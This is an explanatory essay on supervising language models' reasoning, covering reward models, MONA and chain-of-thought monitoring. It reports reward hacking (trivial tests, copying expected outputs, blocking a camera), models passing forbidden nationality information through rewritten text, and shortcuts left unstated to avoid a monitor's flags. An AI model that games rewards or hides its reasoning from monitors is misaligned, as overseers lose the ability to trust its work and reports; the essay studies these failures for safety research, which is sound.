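*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method for writing code that avoids this trade. It gives the process reward only if the program runs correctly, so the reward has the form R_answer · (1 + λ · R_text). A wrong answer gets no reward, however well the text scores. Among right answers, better-scoring text still gets a higher reward, so the text remains a second target, but it can no longer override correctness.

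The same survey reports that models in other studies also added correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few steps, without getting more answers right. A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still lists both as common forms of reward hacking, along with right answers reached through faulty logic.

### What Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved

A learner may need very different amounts of data to find the best policy under two reward schedules, even when that policy is the same for both. Jia and colleagues asked how much a learner loses by seeing only total rewards. In their setting, the learner has a set D of attempts already collected by running an earlier policy, π_off. It sees every step of every attempt but only the total reward. It picks a step-reward function r̂ from a set 𝓡 of candidates, choosing the one whose sums over the steps of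 each attempt best fit the totals. It can then use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards and run any method that needs them.

The theorem limits the error of this procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡| / δ) / |D| )

J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, J_r̂(π) is the same average computed with the learned step rewards, and H is the number of steps. ≲ means the inequality holds up to constant factors. The result assumes that the true step reward is among the candidates. The error shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts |D| grows.

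C measures how well the data cover the behaviour of interest. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π reaches the state and takes the action to how often π_off does. The theorem is useful only if C is moderate, which is its coverage assumption. A learner that sees step rewards needs the same kind of coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

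C compares single actions, which is surprising because a learner that sees only totals might seem to need data that cover whole sequences, a far stronger demand. Suppose there are ten choices between two options, where π_off chooses at random and π always takes the first option. If the state records only how many choices have been made, π takes the first option twice as often as π_off at every choice, so C is 2. But π_off produces the full sequence once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts on average, so the ratio for whole sequences is 1,024. For a given error, the number of attempts in the bound is proportional to the ratio used, so comparing whole sequences instead of single actions would multiply that number by 512.

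This gain disappears for text. When a model writes token by token, the state is everything written so far, so the model can reach the last state only by making all the earlier choices in the same order. C in the example is then 1,024 as well. Jia and colleagues note this in their discussion of a related training method. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both guarantees are now weak. The theorem also covers data collected in advance. For a learner that gathers its own attempts as it goes, Chen and colleagues found an exponential gap, which shows that learning from totals is sometimes much worse.

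A more basic reason the theorem can't settle the dispute over graded reasoning is that it defines the outcome reward as the sum of the step rewards. Applied to the pencil transcript, it compares a learner that receives 2.9 with one that receives 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 1. It does not compare either with a learner that receives only the 1 for the right answer. That learner could never learn from any amount of data that the grader gives higher scores to equations explained in words, because a right answer gets 1 with or without the explanation.

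Jia and colleagues suggest that where process supervision has outperformed outcome supervision in practice, the cause is probably weak algorithms, not any inherent difficulty of learning from outcomes. This is plausible for step rewards that split the answer's reward across the steps. It doesn't apply to marks like those from Lightman and colleagues' labellers, because these contain information that a check of the answer doesn't. The labellers would mark a false statement wrong even if the final answer was right.

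### One problem, three tasks

The formula for R is the same whatever the developer wants from the chain of thought. A model asked about Mara's pencils could write the same three lines of reasoning and the same answer, 24, whether the instruction was "Give the number", "Write a worked solution", or "Enter the number in the stock ledger, and let us see why". Scoring those lines would have a different effect in each case.

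If the task is to give the number, the text is only a means to it, and a good chain of thought is any that leads to 24, even with false starts and repetitions. Giving part of the answer's reward at earlier steps can help the model learn to get there. Scoring the text itself as well can help only indirectly, if high-scoring steps happen to produce more right answers. Otherwise it draws the model away from getting the answer right, as it did when Gao and colleagues' model filled pages with one-word steps.

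When the task is to write a worked solution, the user is asking for the text itself, so the false sentence about each friend getting 12 pencils is a defect in the output even though the total is right. Scoring the steps is then as natural as scoring the number, and is most simply described as outcome supervision of a longer outcome. The developer's main worry is whether the grader scores accurately.

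Ought's process-based design treats intermediate text this way. To answer a question, one network turns it into web searches, another picks relevant extracts, and a third summarizes a long answer. Developers train each network separately on human examples or feedback, so each piece of text is a finished product that the next network uses. Ought concedes that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since training sets their inner layers to whatever makes the whole network work. Even in this design, people supervise the text passed between networks but not the computation inside each one.

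In the ledger example, the reasoning text is evidence about what the model did. Suppose the model sometimes calculates the number and sometimes copies last week's entry, and the manager reads the reasoning to find out which it did. Arithmetic in the reasoning is evidence that the model calculated only if the model writes it more often when it calculates than when it copies. Say it writes arithmetic 90% of the time when it calculates and 20% of the time when it copies. Seeing arithmetic then multiplies the odds that it calculated by 4.5. Now suppose a grader starts rewarding valid arithmetic, and the two figures rise to 99% and 90%. The manager sees arithmetic more often than before, but seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

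These figures are invented, and scoring need not have this effect. A grader that can see a log of the files the model opened could reward the model for mentioning last week's entry whenever it had used that entry, and the text might become more informative. The formula allows either outcome because R_text(x, c) contains no term for whether the text matches the cause of the action. A developer who wants the text to be evidence of that cause needs another source of information about whether they match.

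### What relabelling leaves open

The argument about schedules takes the reward as given and shows that its timing does not affect the target. It does not determine how a model will meet the target, and this depends partly on whether the reasoning is load-bearing. The probability of a given chain of thought and answer is a product of two factors:

π(c, y | x) = π(c | x) · π(y | x, c)

Suppose the model would give the same answers whatever it wrote first, so that c drops out of the last factor. The average reward then splits into one part that depends only on how the model answers and another that depends only on how it writes its reasoning, so training can raise the text score to its maximum without changing any answer. In that case the chain of thought is a second output, and scoring it does not supervise the process of answering. Training on one may still affect the other because both use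 the same weights, but the reward does not require this.

If the answer does depend on the text, a score on the text also changes the answers. Penalising false steps in a long calculation can prevent wrong results. In this case, step scores do supervise how the model works, but they can also do damage if the grader marks down a line the model needed. Most transcripts probably contain some text that the answer depends on and some that it doesn't, and a single score covers both. A small model might need to write out a subtraction that a large model could skip, so a developer can't tell from the reward formula alone whether the answer depends on the text being scored.

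The other open question is what the grader can judge. R_text is the grader's score for the reasoning, which may be far from the reasoning's actual quality, as the 0.98 for "Understand pattern" showed. A better grader would fix this for arithmetic, because everything needed to check a sum is on the page. Checking whether the model got its answer from that sum is harder. One model may calculate 24, while another copies it from last week's ledger and then writes the same three lines. A grader that reads only the transcript has to give both the same reward.

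## Which forms of step-by-step approval remain process supervision?

A reward on reasoning text gives the model the same second target whether it arrives step by step or all at once. The argument for this depends on training that credits each step with later rewards, but a developer can instead reinforce each action only for the approval it gets at the time. The model then has no incentive to use one action to set up another. This restriction applies whatever text the developer scores, even if nobody reads the reasoning. It is the best reason to think that process supervision, in the sense of approving actions, is substantively different from outcome supervision.

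### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues built their training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), on this restriction. The optimisation is myopic because it covers only one step at a time. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges whether that step will help with the rest of the task.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s_i that maximises

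r(s_i, a) + E[ Σ_{j=i+1}^{T} γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j) ]

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the expected sum of all later rewards, with discount factor γ. MONA replaces the second term with a judgement:

r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. In practice, the model completes whole attempts as usual. A program then cuts each attempt into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and updates the model as if every step were a complete task.

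The correct pencil transcript shows the difference. Suppose the grader's scores for its three steps serve as approval, and there is no discount.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Credit in ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Credit in MONA | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

This matters when one step can make later steps easier to score. Suppose the first step is instead to restate the problem, and the grader checks everything else against the restatement. An honest restatement scores 0.9, and the rest of the transcript then scores 2.0 on average. A restatement that leaves out the two friends scores only 0.6 because it seems to lack detail, but the rest becomes much easier and scores 2.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 2.9 and 3.4, and teaches the model to leave out the friends. MONA compares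 only the scores for the first step, 0.9 and 0.6, and teaches the model to keep them. This works even if the grader doesn't recognize that the omission makes later steps easier, as long as it scores the honest restatement slightly higher.

Farquhar and colleagues call leaving out the friends a multi-step reward hack because it takes at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. They prove that MONA removes the incentive for such hacks, using a diagram with arrows from an action, through the states it affects, to the rewards that count in training. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to one of those rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the paths run through every later state and reward, while in MONA they end at the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive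 to influence the approval.

In their definition, a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds with something the model can react to. If a reasoning model writes 2,000 words and then sends an email, with no reward in between, the chain of thought and the email are one step. Approving the email reinforces the reasoning before it, just as rewarding a correct answer would. The reasoning itself is not graded unless the overseer reads it, and each line becomes a step only if the developer scores it separately.

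### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings they designed to make cheating possible. In the two settings with language models, the methods used identical rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In one of these, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems. It first wrote ten tests for each problem, and a fixed copy of the same model scored them for validity and correctness. It then wrote the code. Its reward for the code was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer. They trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation.

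After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was asked to sort a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and code that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the code passed them all, but the code couldn't sort. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward, while MONA did better on independent, high-quality tests.

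Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, noted that trivial tests are also correct, so it isn't obvious why a MONA model would avoid them. Lindner answered that the scoring model, although told to judge correctness, probably also gave thorough tests higher scores. His team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone, but he expected the model would then keep its initial habits, because nothing would push it away from them. The result may therefore depend partly on these higher scores. But the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had the same grader and cheated anyway, so training earlier steps on later rewards must have made a difference.

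The other language-model setting was the loan task, in which the model rewrote a loan application, was penalized if the rewrite mentioned nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the rewrite alone. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

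With ordinary reinforcement learning, the average rose above this limit, although the rewrites received almost no penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the score fell sharply. The rewrites were passing on the information in a form the grader did not catch. MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their score. The pattern held in five runs.

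In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results stayed much the same. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The loan task is therefore good evidence that a reward for the decision can turn an earlier piece of text into a channel for forbidden information, and that MONA prevents this, but much weaker evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide anything.

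The third setting was a 4-by-4 grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, each move loses 0.01, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. They computed the best behaviour for different horizons, from one move ahead to the full 50. With a horizon of one, the agent behaved as intended, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew.

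The approval in this setting came from an ideal agent that always pushes in exactly one box, so good behaviour was already built into the simulated overseer. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the trained agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

The clearest results came from training a neural network on the same grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's released data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a cheating rate of 91.5% and intended behaviour at 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always cheated, and the agent learned to stop cheating. MONA therefore stops reinforcing a way of cheating that an agent already uses, as well as keeping an agent from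 discovering one.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but went back to competing, as they also did with MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning evidently does not always lead to multi-step cheating, even when cheating would earn more reward.

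### Approval that depends on outcomes

Withholding later rewards from a step achieves little if the approval for that step is based on those rewards. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a variant of the loan task. A frozen model made a decision from each rewrite, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. Although training still optimized each step only for its own score, the model again learned to cheat by passing on the applicant's nationality, this time to the frozen model.

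They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is restrictive, because an overseer may recognise a good plan without being able to carry it out. Alternatively, the overseer can judge how useful the action is if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does next. The main language-model experiments used this kind of approval. Asking a prediction market is riskier, since traders may correctly foresee a high reward without caring how the agent will get it. Simulating the consequences is riskier still. If the overseer plays out the real task and calculates approval from the final reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

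By this standard, many automatic step rewards are not the kind of approval MONA needs. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, for example, don't qualify because they depend on whether another model can go on to reach the right answer. This dependence does little harm in mathematics, where a program can check the answer reliably. It would matter more if the final check were something the agent could influence, such as a customer's satisfaction.

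Heath tried to replace the ideal approval in the grid world with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and of cheating, and Heath used the difference between them as the approval. The best run showed no cheating, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath attributes this to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. An agent that seldom completes the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak support for learned approval.

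### Byrnes's version and its cost

Byrnes's reconstruction of Karnofsky's proposal predates MONA, and one of MONA's authors has confirmed that the two are the same idea. Byrnes puts more weight than MONA does on isolating the AI system while it thinks, before people audit the step it proposes. The isolated system has no access to the internet or to people, though it may read a stored copy of the web.

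The isolation is meant to prevent a gradual failure. A system might happen to gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, and do better at its task as a result. Ordinary training would reinforce this, and the system could become bolder and more skilled at it over time. In the proposed scheme, training reinforces only what the system does while isolated, when it cannot acquire money or influence. Byrnes agrees that this solves this particular problem.

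He does not think it solves the problem of a system that develops its own long-term goals and one day acts on them without warning. Long private thinking might even make this more likely, because a system that plans well and anticipates its auditors will produce better proposals. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA offers no guarantee. It removes an incentive to cheat over several steps, but a model could still cheat this way for reasons its training did not directly reward.

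Byrnes's main objection is that this kind of approval limits what the system can do. He imagines an employee who doesn't care whether a project succeeds, only how the next email would look to a boss who judges it before it goes out. Such an employee will do good work only where the boss can recognise it. Suppose an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but to reward it properly, the boss must be able to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar-looking proposals, and that could require much of what the system has learned during the project.

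A system might propose spending $225 on a laser-safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The boss cannot tell whether it really is unsure, so training rewards requests that seem informative to the boss, whether or not they fill a gap in the system's knowledge. Byrnes also expects the scheme to rule out actions that are good for reasons people cannot follow. His example is "move 37", which top players at first took for a mistake when the program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

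Byrnes calls the cost "potentially infinite", meaning that such a system might be unable to do anything significant. He bases this estimate on his view that advanced AI will work differently from today's language models. For the systems available when he wrote, he thought the cost might be zero or even negative.

Farquhar and colleagues concede part of this. They say that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and that MONA could hardly have taught AlphaGo move 37. They do not recommend the method for current systems, whose cheating developers can usually detect and correct. But they deny that the overseer's own ability is a ceiling. Suppose the approval is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action. MONA then selects the action

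argmax_a ( r^I(s, a) + E[V_expert(s′)] )

where s′ is the next state and V_expert is the expert's expected future reward. This is the best available action if the expert does everything afterwards. A standard theorem guarantees that an agent choosing this way in every state earns at least as much as the expert on average, and it may earn more. An agent that imitates the expert perfectly earns only the same. The guarantee assumes exact approval and perfect optimisation, so it proves that improvement is possible without predicting how large it will be.

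In his interview with Filan, Lindner argued on practical grounds that judging an idea is easier than inventing it. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would not have thought of it himself, and a panel of experts could judge better than he does. He hopes MONA could go well beyond human ability, far enough to help automate safety research, for example, though he does not claim it would match ordinary reinforcement learning with a well-specified reward. Filan added that Lee Sedol took AlphaGo's move 37 seriously as soon as he saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. Such an experiment would measure what both sides now judge by intuition.

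Lindner's argument answers the objection about move 37 better than the one about the bolts. A research proposal contains most of what a reader needs to judge it, while the value of asking the supplier the question depends on months of earlier work. Shah has suggested that the overseer of a computer-using agent should see the agent's history and the immediate result of each action. That would supply some of the missing context, but only if the overseer took the time to study it, and long audits are much of the burden Byrnes has in mind. The experiments do not settle this, because their tasks are small enough for an overseer to understand at a glance.

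### Pleasing the overseer

The model can still aim at the overseer's approval within a single step. Some models in the coding experiment wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. This takes only one step, so MONA can't prevent it. The researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long code. Another example is flattery, where a chatbot agrees with a user to get a higher rating. Byrnes expects systems to attach more and more elaborate explanations to their proposals, until the explanations become manipulative, or false wherever the auditors can't check them.

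Farquhar and colleagues accept this as the easier problem. A single step offers fewer ways to mislead an overseer, and it starts from a situation the overseer understands, whereas a long series of steps can lead somewhere unfamiliar. Developers can also shorten the steps until people can judge them. Byrnes accepts Karnofsky's similar argument that a habit of making proposals look better than they are is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. The argument depends on how much the system can do in one step, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a safe step might have to be very short for a very capable system.

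Filan asked Lindner about an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, which is harder to answer by shortening the steps. People approve an action by imagining what will follow, and they can imagine it wrongly. For example, an AI system might write the opening paragraph of a book, and the overseer might approve it, imagining a finished book that sells well and not realising that it will be propaganda. The overseer has then rewarded the start of a long plan, even though no reward from later steps was passed back to it.

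Filan observed that this happens only if the overseer foresees the attractive result but not the objectionable way of reaching it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve, and one who foresees both will refuse. Lindner agreed, and thought this partial foresight would be uncommon in people but more likely in a prediction market. He also conceded that he had no general method for giving approval that avoids the problem.

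Even so, MONA preserves a difference between two ways of supervising actions. In practice, process supervision often adds step scores to later rewards, which favours a process that both looks good and produces a high final reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning had step scores of this kind in all three main settings and still taught the model to cheat. If approval comes before the consequences and later rewards do not flow back, later success cannot reinforce the action that led to it. A developer can have this protection without reading the chain of thought, and so without grading it.

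MONA's protection does not ensure that reasoning text is truthful. If an overseer approves a chain of thought line by line, each line is a small output, and training favours whatever wording the overseer likes. A model that copied its answer could still earn full approval by writing out clean arithmetic. MONA might even weaken the connection between the lines and the answer, because a line no longer gets credit for leading to the right answer unless the overseer could see in advance that it would help.

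## What does a reward on reasoning text teach a model to write?

A grader of reasoning sees only the text, so training makes the model more likely to write whatever scores well alongside a rewarded answer. Sometimes the model can produce that text only by changing how it solves the problem, but often it can solve the problem the same way and describe it differently.

### The price of admitting a shortcut

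The numbers in this example are invented. A model earns a reward of 1 for writing a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time. Someone has left a file of expected outputs in the model's folder, and a program that copies from it passes 90% of the time. To discourage copying, the developer has a grader read the chain of thought and subtract 0.6 from the reward whenever it flags the text for describing the shortcut. When the model copies, the grader flags 95% of the texts that state the shortcut and 5% of those that leave it out. It flags none of the texts from honest attempts.

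| Attempt | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Shortcut, stated | 90% | 95% | 0.90 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.33 |
| Shortcut, unstated | 90% | 5% | 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.87 |

Without the grader, the shortcut earns a reward of 0.90 whether or not the model mentions it, so the reward gives the model no incentive to omit it. With the grader, an honest attempt earns more than the stated shortcut (0.40 versus 0.33), as the developer intended. But the unstated shortcut earns 0.87, more than twice as much as an honest attempt.

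The model can learn to take the shortcut silently without intending to deceive. Suppose that before training it is honest in 50% of its attempts, takes the shortcut and says so in 45%, and takes it silently in 5%. The average reward is then about 0.39. Honest attempts score about 0.01 above that average, stated shortcuts 0.06 below it and silent ones 0.48 above it, so training reinforces silent shortcuts far more strongly than honest attempts, even though they are the rarest behaviour. If the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, about 56% of the problems will include at least one silent shortcut. If the model never took the shortcut silently, training would have no such attempt to reinforce, and honest attempts would slowly become more common relative to stated shortcuts.

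The penalty would have to exceed 10, ten times the reward for passing the tests, for honesty to score higher than the unstated shortcut. Even that would work only because this grader never flags honest text. If it also flagged 5% of the honest attempts, the expected penalties would be equal, and the unstated shortcut would stay 0.50 ahead at any penalty. With the penalty at 0.6, the grader would need to flag more than 83% of the unstated shortcuts, which is hard to do by reading text that doesn't mention them.

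### A book of solutions

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found the same incentive in existing reward models. They gave a small language model algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. A reward model then scored each response from the text alone. Correct answers scored highly but lost reward if the explanation admitted using the book.

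The language model was already using the book before any further training. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when the researchers swapped the solution for an unrelated one, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. When the researchers sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the one the reward model preferred, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of this accuracy gain came from choosing better responses in general, because the advantage from having the book fell from 18.8 points to 15.0.

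A second task gives clearer evidence. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that named an occupation, and the prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues measured the occupation's influence by replacing its name with a neutral word such as "person". Selecting the best of 16 responses raised that influence from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

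They then gave the reward model the information it lacked. They ran each prompt again without the solution or the occupation, and if the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that it had used the cue. In the pronoun task, after training on ordinary scores from the larger of their two reward models, 20.8% of responses relied on a stereotype without saying so. Training on the corrected scores reduced this to 10.7%. The results for the math book were weaker, and one version of the correction did not help. The method also requires someone to know which cue to remove. Still, it moves the penalty from mentioning the cue to using it. If the grader in the invented example could check which files the model had opened, and flagged 95% of shortcuts regardless of what the model wrote, both kinds of shortcut would be worth 0.33, less than an honest attempt.

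### When the model needs the words

Now suppose the expected outputs are in a code that the model usually has to work through in writing. The shortcut still passes 90% of the time when the model writes it out, but only 30% of the time when it doesn't. The unstated shortcut is then worth 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, less than the stated shortcut at 0.33 and honesty at 0.40, so the same grader with the same penalty now teaches the model to be honest.

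The model relies on the text here, since leaving it out lowers the chance of passing by 60 percentage points. If the unwritten shortcut passed less than 43% of the time, the honest approach would earn more reward. But the model needs only the content of the text, not any particular phrase. If it could write the decoding steps in words that the grader flagged only 20% of the time, the shortcut would earn an average reward of 0.78.

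Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its thoughts from its propensity to do so when it doesn't need to. They consider it unclear how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research applies this distinction to training in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It thinks that training against a chain of thought mostly reduces the propensity and does not make the model much better at thinking without writing.

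In the first version of the example, only propensity kept the shortcut in the text, since the model passed 90% of the time with or without writing it. In the second version, training could remove the text only by raising the 30% pass rate the model had without it. Redwood Research's view is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits these incentives. If it is right, scoring will first remove remarks the model doesn't need for the task, such as a candid comment about its motives, and long calculations will remain for longer.

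The need to write can also shrink. An unwritten shortcut that passes earns nearly the full reward, so training reinforces whatever made it pass. If its pass rate climbs from 30% to above 43%, the unstated shortcut again earns more on average than honesty. More capable models may need less text from the start. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal states while it was still reasoning. On the same general-knowledge questions, the probes could generally predict larger models' answers earlier than smaller models' answers.

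A developer can test whether text is load-bearing by changing it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose removing the chain of thought, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. Each time, they compare the probability of the model's answer before and after the change. For removal, the score is

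Necessity = (log p_with − log p_without) / −(log p_with + log p_without)

where p_with and p_without are the probabilities of the answer with and without the text. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about 0.84, and if it stays the same, the score is 0. A model that loses accuracy after a paraphrase was relying on the exact wording, perhaps as a code.

The replacement test checks whether a model needs the content of its chain of thought or only the extra internal computation it does while producing the tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that performance can improve when the context includes filler tokens, the same meaningless sequence for every question. Removing a chain of thought could therefore lower accuracy even if the model didn't need its content. Liu and colleagues validated their tests on models they had deliberately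 trained to have each problem, so it is less certain how well the tests work on models that develop these problems on their own.

Even a model that needs its chain of thought to reach an answer may leave out the fact a reader is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave language models difficult medical cases. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. They then removed one fact about the patient and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. For example, if the model is right in 50% of attempts when it is told the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, that fact influenced at least a fifth of the right answers it gave when told.

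By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. A model may need to write out a conversion of laboratory values but take the patient's sex into account without writing anything. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when handling a fact such as the patient's sex takes enough consecutive steps of computation. Similarly, in the programming example, a model that needs many lines to write its program may need none to open the file.

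### Text that outlives its use

Models sometimes keep writing reasoning that their answers no longer depend on. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on an AI safety forum, calls such text vestigial. Training reinforces whole attempts, so according to the post, a sentence can persist simply because it used to appear in rewarded attempts.

*Do models say what they learn?* trained a model to approve or reject loans according to a simple rule, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, later made the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning first. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. When it wrote its reasoning first, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time.

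The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the drop is large. If the rule approved half of the applications, guessing would score 50%, and the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The text may have influenced some decisions. For instance, a sentence that called an applicant's finances precarious could have made the model more likely to reject the application.

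A sentence in a model's reasoning can appear with correct answers without helping to produce them. It may have helped before the model learned to do without it, but it may also tend to follow earlier text that helped, or have appeared with correct answers by chance in a small sample. Once the model is right equally often whatever reasoning it writes, rewarding correct answers no longer favours any of this text, but it doesn't remove it either.

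The loan study fits this account. When the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, discussing income tended to lead to the right decision, and training made it more common. When the researchers reversed the rule, the usual remarks about income led to wrong decisions, and training then favoured reasoning that played income down or focused on something else, such as a master's degree.

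A grader can reward a model for keeping reasoning text it no longer needs. If the grader rewards valid arithmetic, a model that can solve the problem about Mara's pencils without written steps still earns points for writing the three lines. A length penalty has the opposite effect. In the comments on the vestigial reasoning post, a reader argued that such a penalty would remove most useless text, and the post's author agreed that it probably would. But a length penalty also grades the chain of thought, and the author worried that it would encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. In the loan task, it might leave no reasoning for a monitor to read.

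### When does such text mislead?

Whether leftover text misleads depends on what the reader wants from it. Suppose the loan model writes that it is approving an applicant for being Canadian, but would have approved them without writing anything. A reader can learn the model's rule from that sentence, but would be wrong to expect a different decision if it were deleted. If the model cites the applicant's master's degree instead, the reader would be misled about the rule as well.

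Reasoning text can also give a false impression of when the model settled on its answer. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a monitor that read only the text. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the start of its reasoning, long before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, probe and monitor improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer as it wrote. For another model, GPT-OSS, the gap was considerable even on the science questions, so a difficult question does not guarantee that the text will show when the model settles on its answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly found that in four reasoning models, most segments of the reasoning had no effect on whether the model refused a request.

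The text can still be useful evidence despite these findings. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a chain of thought may hold enough information for monitoring even when it leaves things out. METR recommends treating it as a scratchpad for planning and memory, not as the model's account of its own reasoning. A scratchpad is good evidence of work the model could not have done without it, but much weaker evidence of why the model did that work.

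### Three results that can look alike

Grading can improve a model's reasoning, make its text less revealing, or have no measurable effect. The grader's flags don't reliably show which has happened. The table gives invented figures for the earlier programming task, in which the model doesn't need to write the shortcut down. It covers 100 attempts before training and three possible results of training.

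| | Takes the shortcut | States it | Flags | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 45 | 43 | 65 |
| Better reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Less revealing text | 50 | 5 | 7 | 65 |
| No measurable change | 48 | 43 | 41 | 64 |

Flags fall from 43 to 9 if the model mostly stops taking the shortcut, and to 7 if it mostly stops mentioning it. A log of opened files would distinguish the two cases, because the model takes the shortcut in 10 attempts in the first case and 50 in the second. Without a log, the developer can delete the file of expected outputs and run the problems again. If every attempt is then honest and 40 pass, the file was adding 5 passes if the model had mostly stopped taking the shortcut, and 25 if it had mostly stopped mentioning it. If more than 40 pass, the model has also become better at solving the problems honestly.

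Researchers also need to check how much the text reveals. If training makes it less revealing, the model states only 5 of its 50 shortcuts, compared with 45 before. OpenAI calls this kind of test an intervention evaluation. Researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. In OpenAI's process evaluations, the model solves problems that have only a few possible solution routes, and researchers check whether a monitor can tell which route it took. Both evaluations measure how informative the text is, and a model that takes fewer shortcuts could get the same score as one that takes just as many as before. Researchers therefore need to measure behaviour separately.

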